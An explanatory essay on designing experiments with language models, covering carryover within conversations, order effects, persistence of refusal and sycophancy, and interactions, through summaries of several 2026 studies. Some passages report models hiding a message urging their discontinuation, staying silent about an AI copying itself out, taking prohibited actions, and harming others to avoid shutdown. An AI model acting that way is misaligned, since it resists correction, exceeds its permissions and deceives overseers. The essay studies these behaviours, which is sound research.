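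Nor does the crossover offer extra precision in return, since separate runs of one model have no individual differences for it to cancel.

In drug trials, researchers limit carryover with a washout period, during which the first drug leaves the patient's body. Waiting doesn't remove earlier text from a conversation's context, so the nearest equivalent is a new session, provided that the product doesn't load saved memories of old chats into it.

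### Question order in surveys

Pollsters have long known that an earlier question can change the answer to a later one. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) describes a Gallup poll from September 1997. Gallup asked half the respondents whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and then asked them the same question about Al Gore. It asked the other half about Gore first.

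| | Clinton honest | Gore honest | Gore's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings when the question came first | 50% | 68% | 18 points |
| Ratings when the question came second | 57% | 60% | 3 points |

Clinton's rating rose by 7 points and Gore's fell by 8. A position effect alone would have moved both ratings in the same direction, so the carryover from the two questions must have differed by about 15 points.

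Gore's lead was nevertheless nearly the same in both orders, at 10 points among respondents who rated Clinton first and 11 points among those who rated Gore first. Among people who had not yet rated the other man, the lead was 18 points. Someone who took the similarity between the two orders as a sign that order made no difference would average them and report a lead of 10.5 points, which is 7.5 points too low. That shortfall is half of the 15-point difference in carryover, as the crossover model predicts.

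Simple copying would produce this kind of agreement. In one mechanism that Kang analyses, the respondent repeats the first answer with probability r and otherwise answers the second question as if it had come first. Each second-place rating then moves a fraction r of the way towards the other question's first-place rating. With r = 0.4, Clinton's second-place rating would be 50 + 0.4 × 18 = 57.2% and Gore's 68 − 0.4 × 18 = 60.8%, both close to the poll's figures.

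Copying cannot fully explain people's answers, though. With these ratings, it predicts that 30% of respondents would give different answers about the two men, but only about 22% did. Kang also cites work in which Wang and colleagues rejected a model of this type based on human data.

In the spreadsheet experiment, running both orders wouldn't reveal copying. Suppose r is again 0.4 and there is no position effect. After a control request, the assistant catches the error in 68% of requests with the remark, instead of 60%. After a request with the remark, it catches the error in 72% of control requests, instead of 80%. Both orders then show an effect of −12 points, although the true effect is −20.

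### One token of earlier text

In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) measured the size of carryover in real models using about the smallest possible change to a conversation. The study covers 120 activities, foods, animals and social groups, with six yes-or-no questions about each. For chess, these include whether it is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. Pairing each question with every other question about the same subject, in both orders, gives 30 pairs per subject and 3,600 in all.

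In the main version, the system prompt told the model to answer as a randomly selected adult taking a short opinion survey. The user asked the first question, Armstrong wrote "Yes" or "No" into the model's own turn, and the user asked the second question. Each pair of questions needed two conversations, one with each answer. A check confirmed that the two differed in exactly one token, so any difference in the second answer had to come from that token.

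Armstrong calls the effect of that token the *coupling* and measures it in log odds:

coupling = log odds of "Yes" after a first "Yes" − log odds of "Yes" after a first "No"

If the model answers "Yes" to the second question 60% of the time after a "Yes" to the first and 50% of the time after a "No", the coupling is log 1.5 − log 1 = 0.41. The coupling is positive when the second answer moves towards the first and negative when it moves away.

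The study covers 22 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, from four families, ranging from 0.5 billion to about 72 billion parameters. In 21 of them, swapping the token changed the probability of a "Yes" to the second question by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model and ignoring direction. In the other model, Qwen3-0.6B, the average was 71 points. So changing one earlier word can shift an answer as much as the deadline does in the spreadsheet example.

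The direction of the change is harder to predict. In Qwen3-0.6B, the second answer moved towards the first in every pair. It did so in only 19% of pairs in Llama-3.1-8B and 12% in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, so in these models an earlier "Yes" usually made another "Yes" less likely. Any later correction for carryover depends on the direction, because movement towards the previous answer makes a condition's effect look too small in a crossover, while movement away makes it look too large.

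#### Inside the models

Armstrong also looked for the source of the effect in the models' internal states. At each layer, a model represents each token as a list of numbers. Subtracting the list for an inserted "No" from the list for an inserted "Yes" gives what Armstrong calls the question's *commitment direction*. The more similar two questions' directions were, the more positive their coupling tended to be. The rank correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.85 across models, measured on subjects that weren't used to choose the layer.

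Armstrong averaged these directions over many questions to get one shared direction per model, then fixed the internal states at an average value along that direction across a band of layers. This removed the information about whether the first answer was "Yes" or "No", and at most 17% of the coupling remained in any model. Doing the same along a random direction left at least 75% of the coupling in each of the 19 instruction-tuned models (those trained to follow instructions). This evidence is causal because Armstrong intervened on the direction.

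The later layers use this information differently across models. Attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones. The ten highest-scoring heads accounted for all of the coupling in the smallest instruction-tuned models but only 28% to 40% of it in the two largest.

Training also changes the effect. Armstrong added a fixed step along the shared direction and measured the share of questions where this pushed the answer the opposite way. Instruction tuning raised that share from 0% to 49% in Mistral-7B and from 0% to 14% in Qwen3-4B. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later release built on the same base model as Qwen3-4B, the share was 96%. A researcher who measures carryover in one release therefore has little reason to expect the same result in the next.

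Changing the system prompt can reverse the effect of an earlier answer on a later one. Armstrong ran six models again with a prompt that described the model as a helpful assistant instead of a survey respondent. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the share of pairs in which the second answer moved towards the first rose from 12% to 81%. The ten attention heads that had produced the effect under the survey prompt now shifted answers in the opposite direction. In the other five models, the corresponding heads still shifted answers in the same direction as before, and the largest change in the share was from 44% to 62%.

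Suppose a researcher compares two system prompts by asking the same 20 questions in one conversation under each. From the second question on, a difference in the answers could come from the prompts' effect on the answer itself or on how the model uses its earlier answers. Asking each question in a fresh session removes the second possibility.

Armstrong also tested removing the carryover inside the model. With the first token of the conversation left alone, holding the shared direction fixed barely worsened predictions of ordinary text in 18 of the 19 instruction-tuned models. But it also changed answers to single questions, which had no earlier turns to influence them. Qwen3-4B kept the same answer to only 66% of these questions, and Qwen3-1.7B to only 60%. Starting a new session is simpler, doesn't alter the model, and works for commercial models whose internals are closed.

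#### From one token to an experiment

Armstrong's figures don't directly measure the carryover in a sequential experiment. The study inserted both answers, including ones the model would almost never give, whereas a real condition only makes some first answers more or less common. Suppose the remark about checking lowers the rate of catching the error by 20 points, and having caught the error once raises the chance of catching it again by 20 points. The carryover through the first answer then differs between the two conditions by 0.2 × 20 = 4 points, which biases the crossover average by only 2 points.

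The first request stays in the context along with the first answer. If the user said in that request that the figures had been checked, the remark is still there when the user sends the request again without it, so the supposed control answer comes from a conversation that contains the treatment. The questions and answers in Armstrong's study do not resemble a spreadsheet task, and Armstrong notes that generated or graded answers may behave differently from inserted ones.

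### Near-certain answers and label choice

Kang tested one of the same models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, to see whether a regularity in human surveys also holds for language models. In the Clinton–Gore poll, the share of respondents who gave different answers to the two questions was almost the same in both orders, 22.1% and 22.5%, even though the individual ratings moved by up to 8 points. Wang and colleagues found that this equality holds approximately across 72 datasets. Kang calls it the *QQ equality*, for "quantum question", because a model borrowed from quantum theory predicts it. The copying rule also predicts it.

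To test the equality without drawing thousands of samples, Kang read the model's probabilities directly. The program records the probability of each answer to the first question, writes each answer in turn into the conversation, and records the probabilities for the second question. Multiplying along each branch gives the probability of each pair of answers:

P(yes, then no) = P(yes to the first) × P(no to the second | yes to the first)

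Kang then repeated the procedure with the questions in the opposite order, using 18 pairs. Ten came from old surveys, three were old survey pairs with the names swapped, and five were new.

The method passed its technical checks, but the model almost always strongly favoured one answer. Kang counts a pair as *saturated* if one answer had a probability above 99% at more than half of the measured points. By this definition, 17 of the 18 pairs were saturated, as were 7 of 8 when Kang asked the model to answer as a survey respondent in a given year.

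Saturation makes order effects look either enormous or absent. In one pair of questions, the probability of a "yes" to one question differed by 99 points between the two orders. In another pair, neither probability changed by even a tenth of a point. Researchers can learn little from such results about a population in which half the people trust Clinton, so Kang argues that they shouldn't treat a model's next-token probabilities as survey responses until they have checked that the probabilities vary enough.

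The same problem can hide carryover in an ordinary experiment. A drop of 2 in the log odds lowers a rate of 50% to 12%, but it lowers a rate of 99.9% only to 99.3%, which is too small a change to notice in 100 sessions. In about two thirds of the pairs Armstrong used for evaluation, the instruction-tuned models gave their answer to the second question a probability of at least 99% when they had no history. Finding no change in a rate near 0% or 100% is therefore weak evidence that the history had no influence. An operator who only cares about the rate may not need stronger evidence.

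Kang also warns that option labels can affect the result. In 13 of the pairs, the model chose between options marked A and B, and Kang tested both ways of assigning the letters. For four of these pairs, whether the QQ equality held depended on the assignment. In another pair, the equality failed under both assignments, but in opposite directions. Disagreement between the two answers was 56 points less likely in the first order than in the second with one assignment and 92 points more likely with the other, so the average, 18 points more likely, is not close to either result.

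A researcher who measures order effects with lettered options should therefore make the assignment of letters a factor, cross it with the order, and report the results for each assignment as well as the average. Kang's pilot covers only one model, with 4 billion parameters, so it doesn't show how often other models are this certain or this sensitive to letters. Researchers can easily check their own model for both before the main experiment.

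### Behaviour that persists from turn to turn

These two studies used inserted answers, so they don't show what happens in conversations where the model writes its own replies. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) examined whether a behaviour in one reply tends to recur in the next. They looked at hallucination (here meaning any wrong answer to a factual question), refusal, and sycophancy (going along with the user's opinion of an answer instead of the facts).

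They built 100 conversations of 20 alternating turns for each combination of model and dataset, using Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each conversation began with a worked example, which in the refusal datasets showed the assistant declining a request. They ordered the questions so that consecutive ones were similar in meaning. They classified the replies by searching for key phrases or the right answer, then checked 900 by hand and found that about 6.5% were misclassified.

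The analysis treats each conversation as a two-state *Markov chain*, a process in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. The behaviour is either present (+) or absent (−) in a reply. Simhi and colleagues add the two probabilities of staying in the same state, which gives the *trace* of the chain's transition matrix:

trace = P(+ | +) + P(− | −)

If the previous reply carries no information about the next one, the trace is 1. Since P(− | −) = 1 − P(+ | −), the amount above 1 has a simple meaning:

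trace − 1 = P(+ | +) − P(+ | −)

The mean trace was 1.31, so on average a behaviour was 31 percentage points more likely after a reply that showed it than after one that did not. Refusal persisted most and hallucination least. On SORRY-Bench, one of the two refusal datasets, the models refused 90% of requests that followed a refusal and 33% of those that followed a reply without one.

The table gives the trace for each dataset in three situations. The first two columns are averages over the three models. The last is the sum of the two probabilities the team reported for a separate test on Llama alone.

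| Behaviour (dataset) | Similar neighbouring questions | Unrelated neighbouring questions | Same question after different replies (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination (Natural Questions) | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| Hallucination (TriviaQA) | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Refusal (SORRY-Bench) | 1.57 | 1.09 | 1.17 |
| Refusal (Do-Not-Answer) | 1.59 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Sycophancy (user gives the right answer) | 1.33 | 1.12 | 1.20 |
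| Sycophancy (user gives a wrong answer) | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.13 |

#### Carryover or similar questions

When Simhi and colleagues shuffled the questions so that consecutive ones were unrelated, the mean trace fell to 1.06. They conclude that carryover depends on a coherent topic, but the first two columns would look much the same if there were no carryover.

Imagine a model that answers every request in a fresh session. It refuses 90% of requests on some topics and 30% on others, and half of the conversations are about each kind. Within a conversation the topic stays the same, so a refusal suggests that the topic is one of the sensitive ones and that the next request will be too. The probability that a refusal follows a refusal is

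(0.9² + 0.3²)/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75,

and the probability that a reply without a refusal follows another is

(0.1² + 0.7²)/(0.1 + 0.7) = 0.625.

The trace is 1.375, even though no reply influenced another. If we shuffle the topics at random, the two probabilities become 0.6 and 0.4 and the trace drops to exactly 1. Having similar topics next to each other can therefore produce persistence that disappears when the topics are shuffled.

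The last column of the table controls for differences between questions. The team took questions that had appeared in several conversations, sometimes after a reply that showed the behaviour and sometimes after one that did not, and compared the answers to the same question. The trace was above 1 in all six datasets, so some of the persistence is probably real carryover. But it looks much smaller than the headline figure. The six values average 1.10, and the excess for refusal falls from 0.57 and 0.59 to 0.17 and 0.05.

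I would not treat that drop as a precise measure of how much similar questions contributed. The last column covers one model instead of three, and only those questions from a reduced pool that happened to follow both kinds of reply. The earlier questions also differed between the conversations, so their content, rather than the behaviour in the reply, may have caused the influence. A branched replay that changed only the previous reply would distinguish between these two causes.

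Simhi and colleagues also computed the trace for two commercial models. It ranged from 1.02 to 1.23 for GPT-5 and from 0.99 to 1.40 for Claude Opus 4.5 across the hallucination and sycophancy datasets. These figures come from the original measure, so similar questions may have inflated them too.

They then compared the models' average internal states with and without each behaviour. The angle between the two averages was widest for refusal, at 34 to 67 degrees, and narrowest for hallucination, at 6 to 14 degrees. Across models and datasets, wider angles went with higher traces (a rank correlation of 0.78). The team describes the model as "geometrically trapped" in its earlier behaviour but acknowledges that the correlation does not establish causation. In the shuffled conversations, the traces fell while the angles hardly changed, so a wide angle alone is not enough to make a behaviour persist.

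#### Unrelated questions as a washout

Putting an unrelated exchange between two conditions in one conversation might help separate them, since persistence was much weaker between unrelated questions. Some results support this. The previous reply had by far the strongest association with the next one, and replies two or three steps back had a weaker one. If the chain depended only on its current state, the influence of a reply t steps back would be (trace − 1)ᵗ. For a trace of 1.59, this is 59 points after one step, 35 after two, 21 after three, and less than 1 after ten.

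In a less encouraging test, the team had the models always choose the most likely next token, so when a question got different answers in two conversations, the earlier text almost certainly caused the difference. In conversations on related topics, Llama showed the behaviour only some of the time for 9% to 33% of the repeated questions, depending on the dataset. In conversations on unrelated topics, the range was still 8% to 25%.

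The trace detects only the tendency to repeat the previous reply's behaviour. Unrelated questions can reduce that tendency to nearly nothing while earlier turns still change answers in other ways. An unrelated exchange is therefore a poor substitute for an empty context, and its own text may also affect the answer.

### Successive prompts or one prompt

Researchers who run each condition in its own session still have to decide whether to introduce the condition in an earlier turn. For example, a user's statement that the figures were checked can go in the same message as the request or in a separate message before it.

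*A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* uses the second method in an experiment on music recommendations. Each run starts a new client with no context. The researchers give the model a piece of information in the first prompt, then ask it to name the best music album ever, answering with only the band and album. This question is the same in every arm. They ran each arm 50 times at each of three temperatures on Google's gemini-3.1-flash-lite.

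With no earlier prompt and at the lowest temperature, the model named *The Dark Side of the Moon* in 90% of runs. The table shows how often it did so after various first prompts.

| Information in the first prompt | Runs naming *The Dark Side of the Moon* |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| The user is male | 92% |
| The user is female | 100% |
| The user is Spanish | 80% |
| The user is American | 36% |
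| The album is overrated | 74% |
| The user doesn't like the album | 0% |

With 50 runs per arm, differences of 10 points or less could easily be chance, but the two largest are unlikely to be. Stating that the user is American moved the answer far more than calling the album overrated did.

These arms differ in what the first prompt contains, so comparing them measures the effect of the information. Measuring the effect of delivery requires two arms with the same information, one that gives it in advance and one that gives it in the same message as the question. Laban and colleagues made this kind of comparison by giving a task's instructions either all at once or one piece per turn, and found that accuracy was far lower when the instructions came in pieces. In Marks and Vollberg's work, the shape of Kimi K2.5's ratings of money also depended on whether it rated the amounts in succession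 or together.

Splitting one message into several changes at least three things. First, the model receives different tokens even if the user's words are identical, because software converts a chat into a single text with markers for where each turn begins and who wrote it. Kang therefore kept the questions in separate turns, since merging them would have changed the conditions under which the model answered. Second, the model now replies between the messages, and those replies become part of the context. Third, the model writes its early replies before it has all the information.

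Three arms can separate some of this:

| Arm | What comes before the final answer |
|---|---|
| One message | All the information and the question together |
| Split, fixed replies | The same sentences in separate messages, with "Noted." as the assistant's reply to each |
| Split, own replies | The same sentences in separate messages, with replies that the model generates |

The difference between the first two arms is the effect of splitting the message and adding the short fixed replies, and the difference between the last two is the effect of the model's own replies. If most of the loss appears only in the last arm, the user could avoid it by asking the assistant not to attempt the task until it has all the information. If most of the loss already appears in the second arm, that request won't help much, and it would be better to put everything into one message.

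A study of the remark about checked figures should deliver the remark the way users do, and many of them may mention the check well before they ask for the summary. Sending the four versions of the request one after another in a single chat instead creates a conversation in which the user has already asked for the same summary up to three times, which hardly any users do.

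## How often the effect of one variable depends on another

The more common interactions are, the more a researcher misses by leaving out the combined arms. Four experiments from 2026 give some evidence on how common they are with language models. The strength of that evidence depends on the scale on which the researchers measured the effects and on whether they ran enough sessions to detect an interaction.

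### Percentage points and odds

Suppose an assistant leaks confidential information in 1% of control sessions, 5% of sessions where the user only mentions a deadline, and 5% of sessions where the user only claims to have a manager's approval. If the two remarks don't interact, what should the rate be with both?

In percentage points, each remark adds 4, so the answer is 1 + 4 + 4 = 9%. On the odds, each remark multiplies instead of adding:

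Control: 0.01/0.99 = 0.0101

Either remark: 0.05/0.95 = 0.0526, which is 5.21 times as high

Both remarks: 0.0101 × 5.21 × 5.21 = 0.274, which is a rate of about 21.5%

If the true rate with both remarks is 15%, one researcher can report that the remarks reinforce each other, because 15% is more than 9%, while another can report from the same data that they weaken each other, because 15% is less than 21.5%. These two predictions are far apart because the rates are low. In the spreadsheet example, where the rates were between 60% and 80%, the predictions were only 3 points apart. Safety researchers often study rare behaviour, so the choice of scale matters more to them than to most experimenters.

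Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, measure effects on the odds. They argue that a rise from 1% to 5% is much more significant than a rise from 50% to 54%, although both are 4 points. Doubling the odds takes a rate from 1% to about 2%, from 33% to 50%, or from 96% to 98%, and they want a scale that treats these changes as equal. An operator who has to deal with the leaks may prefer percentage points, because a 4-point rise means 400 more leaks per 10,000 sessions whatever the starting rate. Finding "no interaction on the odds" would not reassure that operator, because the second remark still adds 4 points by itself and 16.5 points when the first is already there.

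Some interactions appear whether effects are measured in rates or in odds. A factor that raises the rate in one setting and lowers it in another does the same to the odds, so reversals of this kind are the clearest evidence that an effect depends on the setting.

### The number of sessions an interaction needs

In a balanced two-by-two experiment with N sessions, each arm has N/4 of them, so the mean of each arm has a variance of 4s²/N. The interaction combines all four means:

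(both − B alone) − (A alone − control)

The variances add up to 16s²/N for the interaction, compared with 4s²/N for a main effect, so the interaction's standard error is twice as large. If the interaction is also half the size of the main effect, its ratio to its standard error is a quarter of the main effect's. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of sessions, so the researcher needs 4² = 16 times as many sessions to detect the interaction as reliably as the main effect.

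An interaction of that size can still be important. The table shows four ways in which factor A could have a main effect of 10 points. The last column gives the number of sessions needed for an 80% chance of detecting the interaction at the 5% level, with rates near 50%. Detecting the main effect takes about 785 sessions.

| Effect of A without B | Effect of A with B | Interaction | Sessions needed |
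|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 10 points | 0 | – |
| 7.5 points | 12.5 points | 5 points | 12,560 |
| 5 points | 15 points | 10 points | 3,140 |
| 0 | 20 points | 20 points | 785 |

In the second row, A's effect is two thirds larger in one setting than in the other, and an experiment that easily detects the main effect will usually miss this difference. The interaction in the last row is much easier to detect. When a factor has no effect in one setting, the interaction is twice as large as the main effect, and detecting either takes the same number of sessions. Experiments of ordinary size will therefore detect interactions in which one factor determines whether another has any effect, but miss most moderate ones.

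Adding more factors to a balanced design doesn't change the variance of each interaction estimate, which is 16s²/N, but it does add pairs to test. Twelve factors make 66 pairs, so a researcher who wants to limit false alarms might divide the 5% significance threshold by 66. Detecting an interaction of 5 points then takes about 28,000 sessions.

### Twelve factors in eleven environments

Järviniemi and colleagues ran their study at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. They registered their research questions and methods in advance. They wanted to know which features of a situation lead a model to misbehave, and in particular whether models misbehave more when doing so would serve one of their goals.

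The study's 11 environments are simulated workplaces that each give the model an opportunity for *unsanctioned behaviour*, meaning acting on its own in a way that violates norms or people's intentions. In one environment, the model picks out messages for a chief executive to read, and one of them recommends discontinuing the model. Hiding that message counts as unsanctioned. In another, a security assistant reviews a batch of alerts and may fail to report that an AI has copied itself out of the system. GPT-5 classified the sessions using a written description of the behaviour in each environment.

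The team varied 12 factors. It calls six of them "strategic" because they affect whether misbehaving would help the model reach a goal or avoid a consequence.

| Strategic factor | Levels | Non-strategic factor | Levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated goal in the system prompt | 2 | Instruction about avoiding misaligned behaviour | 5 |
| Conflict between the AI's goal and people's goals | 2 | Instruction to act alone or consult people | 5 |
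| Threat to the AI, such as replacement | 3 | Instruction on how to reason | 6 |
| Human review of the AI's actions | 2 | Amount of irrelevant material | 2 |
| Whether the unsanctioned action would work | 2 | Date of the scenario | 8 |
| Claimed privacy of the AI's reasoning | 8 | Name of the tag around its reasoning | 8 |
| All combinations | 384 | All combinations | 19,200 |

Multiplying the two totals gives 384 × 19,200 = 7,372,800 combinations. The team collected 628,653 sessions from 23 models, enough to cover less than 9% of the combinations once, even with every model and environment pooled. Instead of running every combination, they had a program draw the level of each factor independently in each session. Four environments vary all twelve factors, and the others leave out one to three.

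#### The main effects

The analysis uses the logistic model described earlier, with a separate coefficient for each level of each factor. The four factors with the largest effects were a stated goal, a goal conflict, instructions against acting in ways people would not approve of, and instructions on whether to act independently. Whether the unsanctioned action would work made little difference. The researchers take this as some evidence that the models were not strongly driven by consequences, but they admit that their scenarios presented this factor more subtly than others, such as a threat of replacement.

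To compare the two groups of factors, they fitted one regression with the strategic factors, one with the non-strategic factors, one with all twelve, and one with none. Let A′, B′ and C′ be the improvements of the first three over the last, measured by how much more probable each makes the observed data (on a log scale). The strategic share is

½ × [A′ + (C′ − B′)] / C′.

The first term in the brackets is what the strategic factors explain by themselves, and the second is what they add once the non-strategic factors are already included. The average of the two was slightly more than half of what all twelve factors explain together. This fraction was between 30% and 70% for most of the 17 models with enough data, and the team found no clear trend as models became more capable. They say it is unclear whether half is high or low.

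#### What the appendices add on interactions

The main equation has no interaction terms, so it assumes that each factor multiplies the odds by the same amount regardless of how the other eleven are set. Because the equation works on the odds, a factor's effect in percentage points can still vary with the starting rate.

An appendix reports one exploratory test of that assumption. The researchers tested whether the effectiveness of the unsanctioned action influences the model's behaviour more when the model has a stated goal, when nobody reviews its actions, or when it has particular instructions on how to reason. They found no significant interactions and stopped there, because they expected interactions to be smaller than main effects and harder to estimate, and thought that many would average out across models and environments. This is a reasonable explanation for stopping, but the test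 did not establish that these expectations were correct.

The sampling also made such a test weak. To see more unsanctioned behaviour, the team gave the model a stated goal in 89% of sessions and made the action effective in 85%. Only 0.11 × 0.15 = 1.65% of sessions had neither, or about 41 of the 2,485 sessions for an average pairing of model and environment. The variance of an interaction is s² times the sum of 1/n over the four cells, which is 80s²/N with these proportions and 16s²/N with equal cells. At the study's overall rate of unsanctioned behaviour, 21%, an interaction within one such pairing would have to be about 20 percentage points to have an 80% chance of being detected. Pooling the data makes smaller interactions detectable if they have the same sign in most models and environments.

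Another appendix gives an indirect clue. For a few pairings of model and environment, the researchers took a random subset of the configurations they had already used and ran each one 29 more times, to separate the variation in behaviour that depends on the configuration from chance. An additive model, extended with factors specific to each environment, explained on average roughly half of the variation that depends on the configuration. Interactions might account for some of the other half, but so might details that the model leaves out. In one environment, for example, the program picked at random which transcripts the AI had to review, and the researchers believe that this choice had large effects.

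The evidence that effects depend on the environment is more direct. Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 reacted very strongly to goal conflict, mainly in one environment, where a user asks the assistant to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips. These models almost always sent the email when there was no conflict, but often asked the user for confirmation first when there was one. Asking counted as unsanctioned, although it may have been harmless. When the team excluded this environment and three others where the behaviour was open to interpretation, the effects of a stated goal and of goal conflict shrank greatly in the more capable half of the models.

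Effects also differed between developers. Adding irrelevant material increased unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's models, reduced it in Meta's and had almost no effect on it in Google's, so an average over all 23 models would describe few of them well.

### The system prompt and the user's tone

Finding interactions takes many sessions, and every combination of variables has to occur often. *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (An, Song and colleagues, 2026), another factorial experiment from the same year, met both requirements. It tested six models on multiple-choice questions from a pool of about 30,000 in English and Chinese. In one part, the user also suggested a wrong answer, and another model judged whether the tested model gave in to it.

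The first factor was the system prompt, which told the model to put either accuracy or the user's satisfaction first. The other four were manipulative styles that the user's message could contain:

- *directive control*, which orders the model to obey and not to argue
- *personal derogation*, which suggests that a disappointing answer would prove the model is not so clever
- *conditional approval*, which promises to keep using the model if it answers as the user prefers
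- *reality denial*, which tells the model to accept the user's description of reality and not to mention facts that contradict it

Each style was either present or absent, so there were 2 × 2⁴ = 32 possible prompts, and the team used all of them. They fitted a logistic model with five main effects and an interaction between the system prompt and each of the four styles. They did not estimate the design's six interactions between pairs of styles.

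They coded the levels as −1 and +1, with +1 for the appeasing system prompt and for a style that is present. If β is the coefficient of a style and γ is the coefficient of its interaction with the system prompt, adding the style multiplies the odds of giving in by

e^(2(β − γ)) under the truthful prompt and

e^(2(β + γ)) under the appeasing prompt.

When β and γ are the same size, the style has no effect under one of the two prompts. The style's effect has opposite signs under the two prompts when γ is larger. The table gives the average absolute value of each coefficient over the four styles, and the effect of reality denial under each prompt.

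| Model | Average β | Average γ | Reality denial, truthful prompt | Reality denial, appeasing prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.17 | 0.35 | odds × 3.6 | odds × 0.42 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.26 | 0.29 | odds × 5.1 | odds × 0.53 |
| GPT-5 | 1.21 | 0.30 | odds × 184 | odds × 64 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.27 | 0.02 | odds × 3.3 | odds × 3.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.26 | 0.11 | odds × 2.6 | odds × 4.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.34 | 0.07 | odds × 6.5 | odds × 3.7 |

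For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the interactions are on average twice as large as the main effects of the styles. Reality denial made the model much more likely to give in under the truthful prompt and less likely under the appeasing one. Its main effect multiplied the odds of giving in by only 1.23 and was not statistically significant, so a researcher who looked only at main effects would miss both changes.

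By contrast, the three smaller Qwen3 models, whose parameters are public, show no significant interactions on this outcome, and the effects of the styles are close to additive on the log-odds scale. An and colleagues treat the two patterns as distinct regimes. They suggest that models like Gemini may have some built-in moderation that resists manipulation under certain objectives, but the experiment cannot test this.

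Seven of the 24 interactions in the six models are significant, compared with about one expected by chance, and all seven are in the commercial models. But the same prompts and models can look additive on one measure and not on another. When An and colleagues measured whether the answers were correct, every model had at least one significant interaction. In the three smaller Qwen3 models, the average interaction on this measure was about half to three quarters as large as the average effect of a style.

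These results come from multiple-choice questions and deliberately manipulative messages, so they may not carry over to ordinary requests. But they show that changing the system prompt can reverse the effect of something in the user's message, so findings from testing user messages under one system prompt may not hold under another.

### Combinations in which nothing can happen

The largest interaction in the four studies is less informative than it looks. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, studied AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) in simulated jobs such as sorting a mailbox or releasing software. The team, from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, crossed three factors with two levels each:

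- whether the task came with pressure, such as an imminent release date
- whether the operator's prohibitions were still in the agent's context or had gone missing
- whether the agent had a tool that could carry out a prohibited action

The experiment tested all eight combinations five times on each of five models in each of six kinds of job, for 1,200 runs. The outcome measured was violations, meaning unauthorised actions that took effect. The table averages over the two levels of pressure, with 300 runs in each cell.

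| | No prohibited action available | Prohibited action available |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibitions in the context | 0% | 9.3% |
| Prohibitions missing | 0% | 55.0% |

The interaction is (55.0 − 9.3) − (0 − 0) = 45.7 points, which Ying and colleagues describe as strongly super-additive. But the left column had to be zero. An agent without a tool for deleting messages can't delete any, whatever its context contains, so half of the 1,200 runs could not have ended in a violation. Any factor that has an effect when the action is available would show this kind of interaction, because it can have no effect when the action is unavailable.

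The informative comparison is in the right column, where omitting the prohibitions raises the rate from 9.3% to 55%. Because only one variable changes, a researcher whose control arm included the tool would need only two arms to make this comparison. They would get the full effect of 45.7 points instead of the main effect of 22.8, which averages the full effect with the zero effect found without the tool. Ying and colleagues also made such a comparison. In ten new kinds of job, always under pressure and with the tool available, agents committed violations in 62% of 250 runs without the prohibitions and in none of 250 runs with them.

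If the control arm had lacked the tool, the two single changes would have produced 0% and 9.3%, and the 55% would have been a surprise. But someone who knows what the tool does would be unlikely to choose that control arm to study obedience. Some apparent interactions only reflect whether the outcome is possible in a given arm, and a researcher can often work that out before running anything.

Pressure and missing prohibitions are the only pair of variables in this experiment for which an interaction was possible but not certain. The published totals for the 600 runs in which the tool was available can be used to calculate whether they interacted.

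| | Low pressure | High pressure | Effect of pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibitions in the context | 13 of 150 (8.7%) | 15 of 150 (10.0%) | +1.3 points |
| Prohibitions missing | 74 of 150 (49.3%) | 91 of 150 (60.7%) | +11.3 points |

Pressure seems to matter more once the prohibitions are gone. The difference between its two effects is 10 points, but the standard error is about 6.6 points even if every run counts as independent, so chance could explain it. Pressure multiplies the odds by 1.17 in the first row and 1.58 in the second, which is even weaker evidence of a difference. The study's 1,200 runs therefore do not settle its only open question about interactions.

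Ying and colleagues also report the effect of pressure separately for each model when the prohibitions are missing and the tool is available. The effect ranges from +26.6 points for GPT-5.6 Luna to −6.7 for MiniMax M2.7. With 30 runs at each level, these differences have standard errors of roughly 10 to 13 points, so five models with the same true effect would fairly often show a spread this wide.

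### The same changes from two baselines

To check whether the background matters, a researcher can repeat a one-variable-per-arm experiment from a second control arm. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports two such experiments on Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. The paper studies agents that harm others to stay useful to someone or to avoid being shut down. In one of its 16 scenarios, a patient has only mild arthritis, but the clinic's revenue target rewards referrals for surgery. The agent has three proper tools and three harmful ones, and the misalignment rate is the share of runs in which the agent's final action is harmful.

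Both experiments started from high stakes, an explicit instruction to put someone's interests first, no ethical guidance and no statement about who is liable. They were meant to differ in how the simulated environment reacts to a harmful tool. The earlier environment blocked the tool, while the later one gave strong warnings but let the action go ahead. The table shows how many points each change added to or subtracted from the baseline rate.

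| Change from the baseline | Harmful tools blocked (baseline 79.7%) | Warnings only (baseline 70.3%) |
|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | −11.3 | +17.9 |
| Utilitarian guidance (maximise overall welfare) | −22.9 | +28.4 |
| Virtue guidance (be loyal, reliable and obedient) | −9.8 | +22.6 |
| Rule-based guidance | −7.8 | −4.7 |
| Goal only implied | −18.0 | −26.1 |
| Agent liable | −16.9 | −12.7 |
| User liable | +8.5 | +6.6 |

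Three of the seven changes reverse direction between the columns. Utilitarian guidance looks like one of the best safeguards in the first column but the most dangerous change in the second. If both columns are right, its average effect is less than 3 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model told to weigh costs and benefits may decide to comply when violations are blocked, but use the same reasoning to excuse a violation when they are not.

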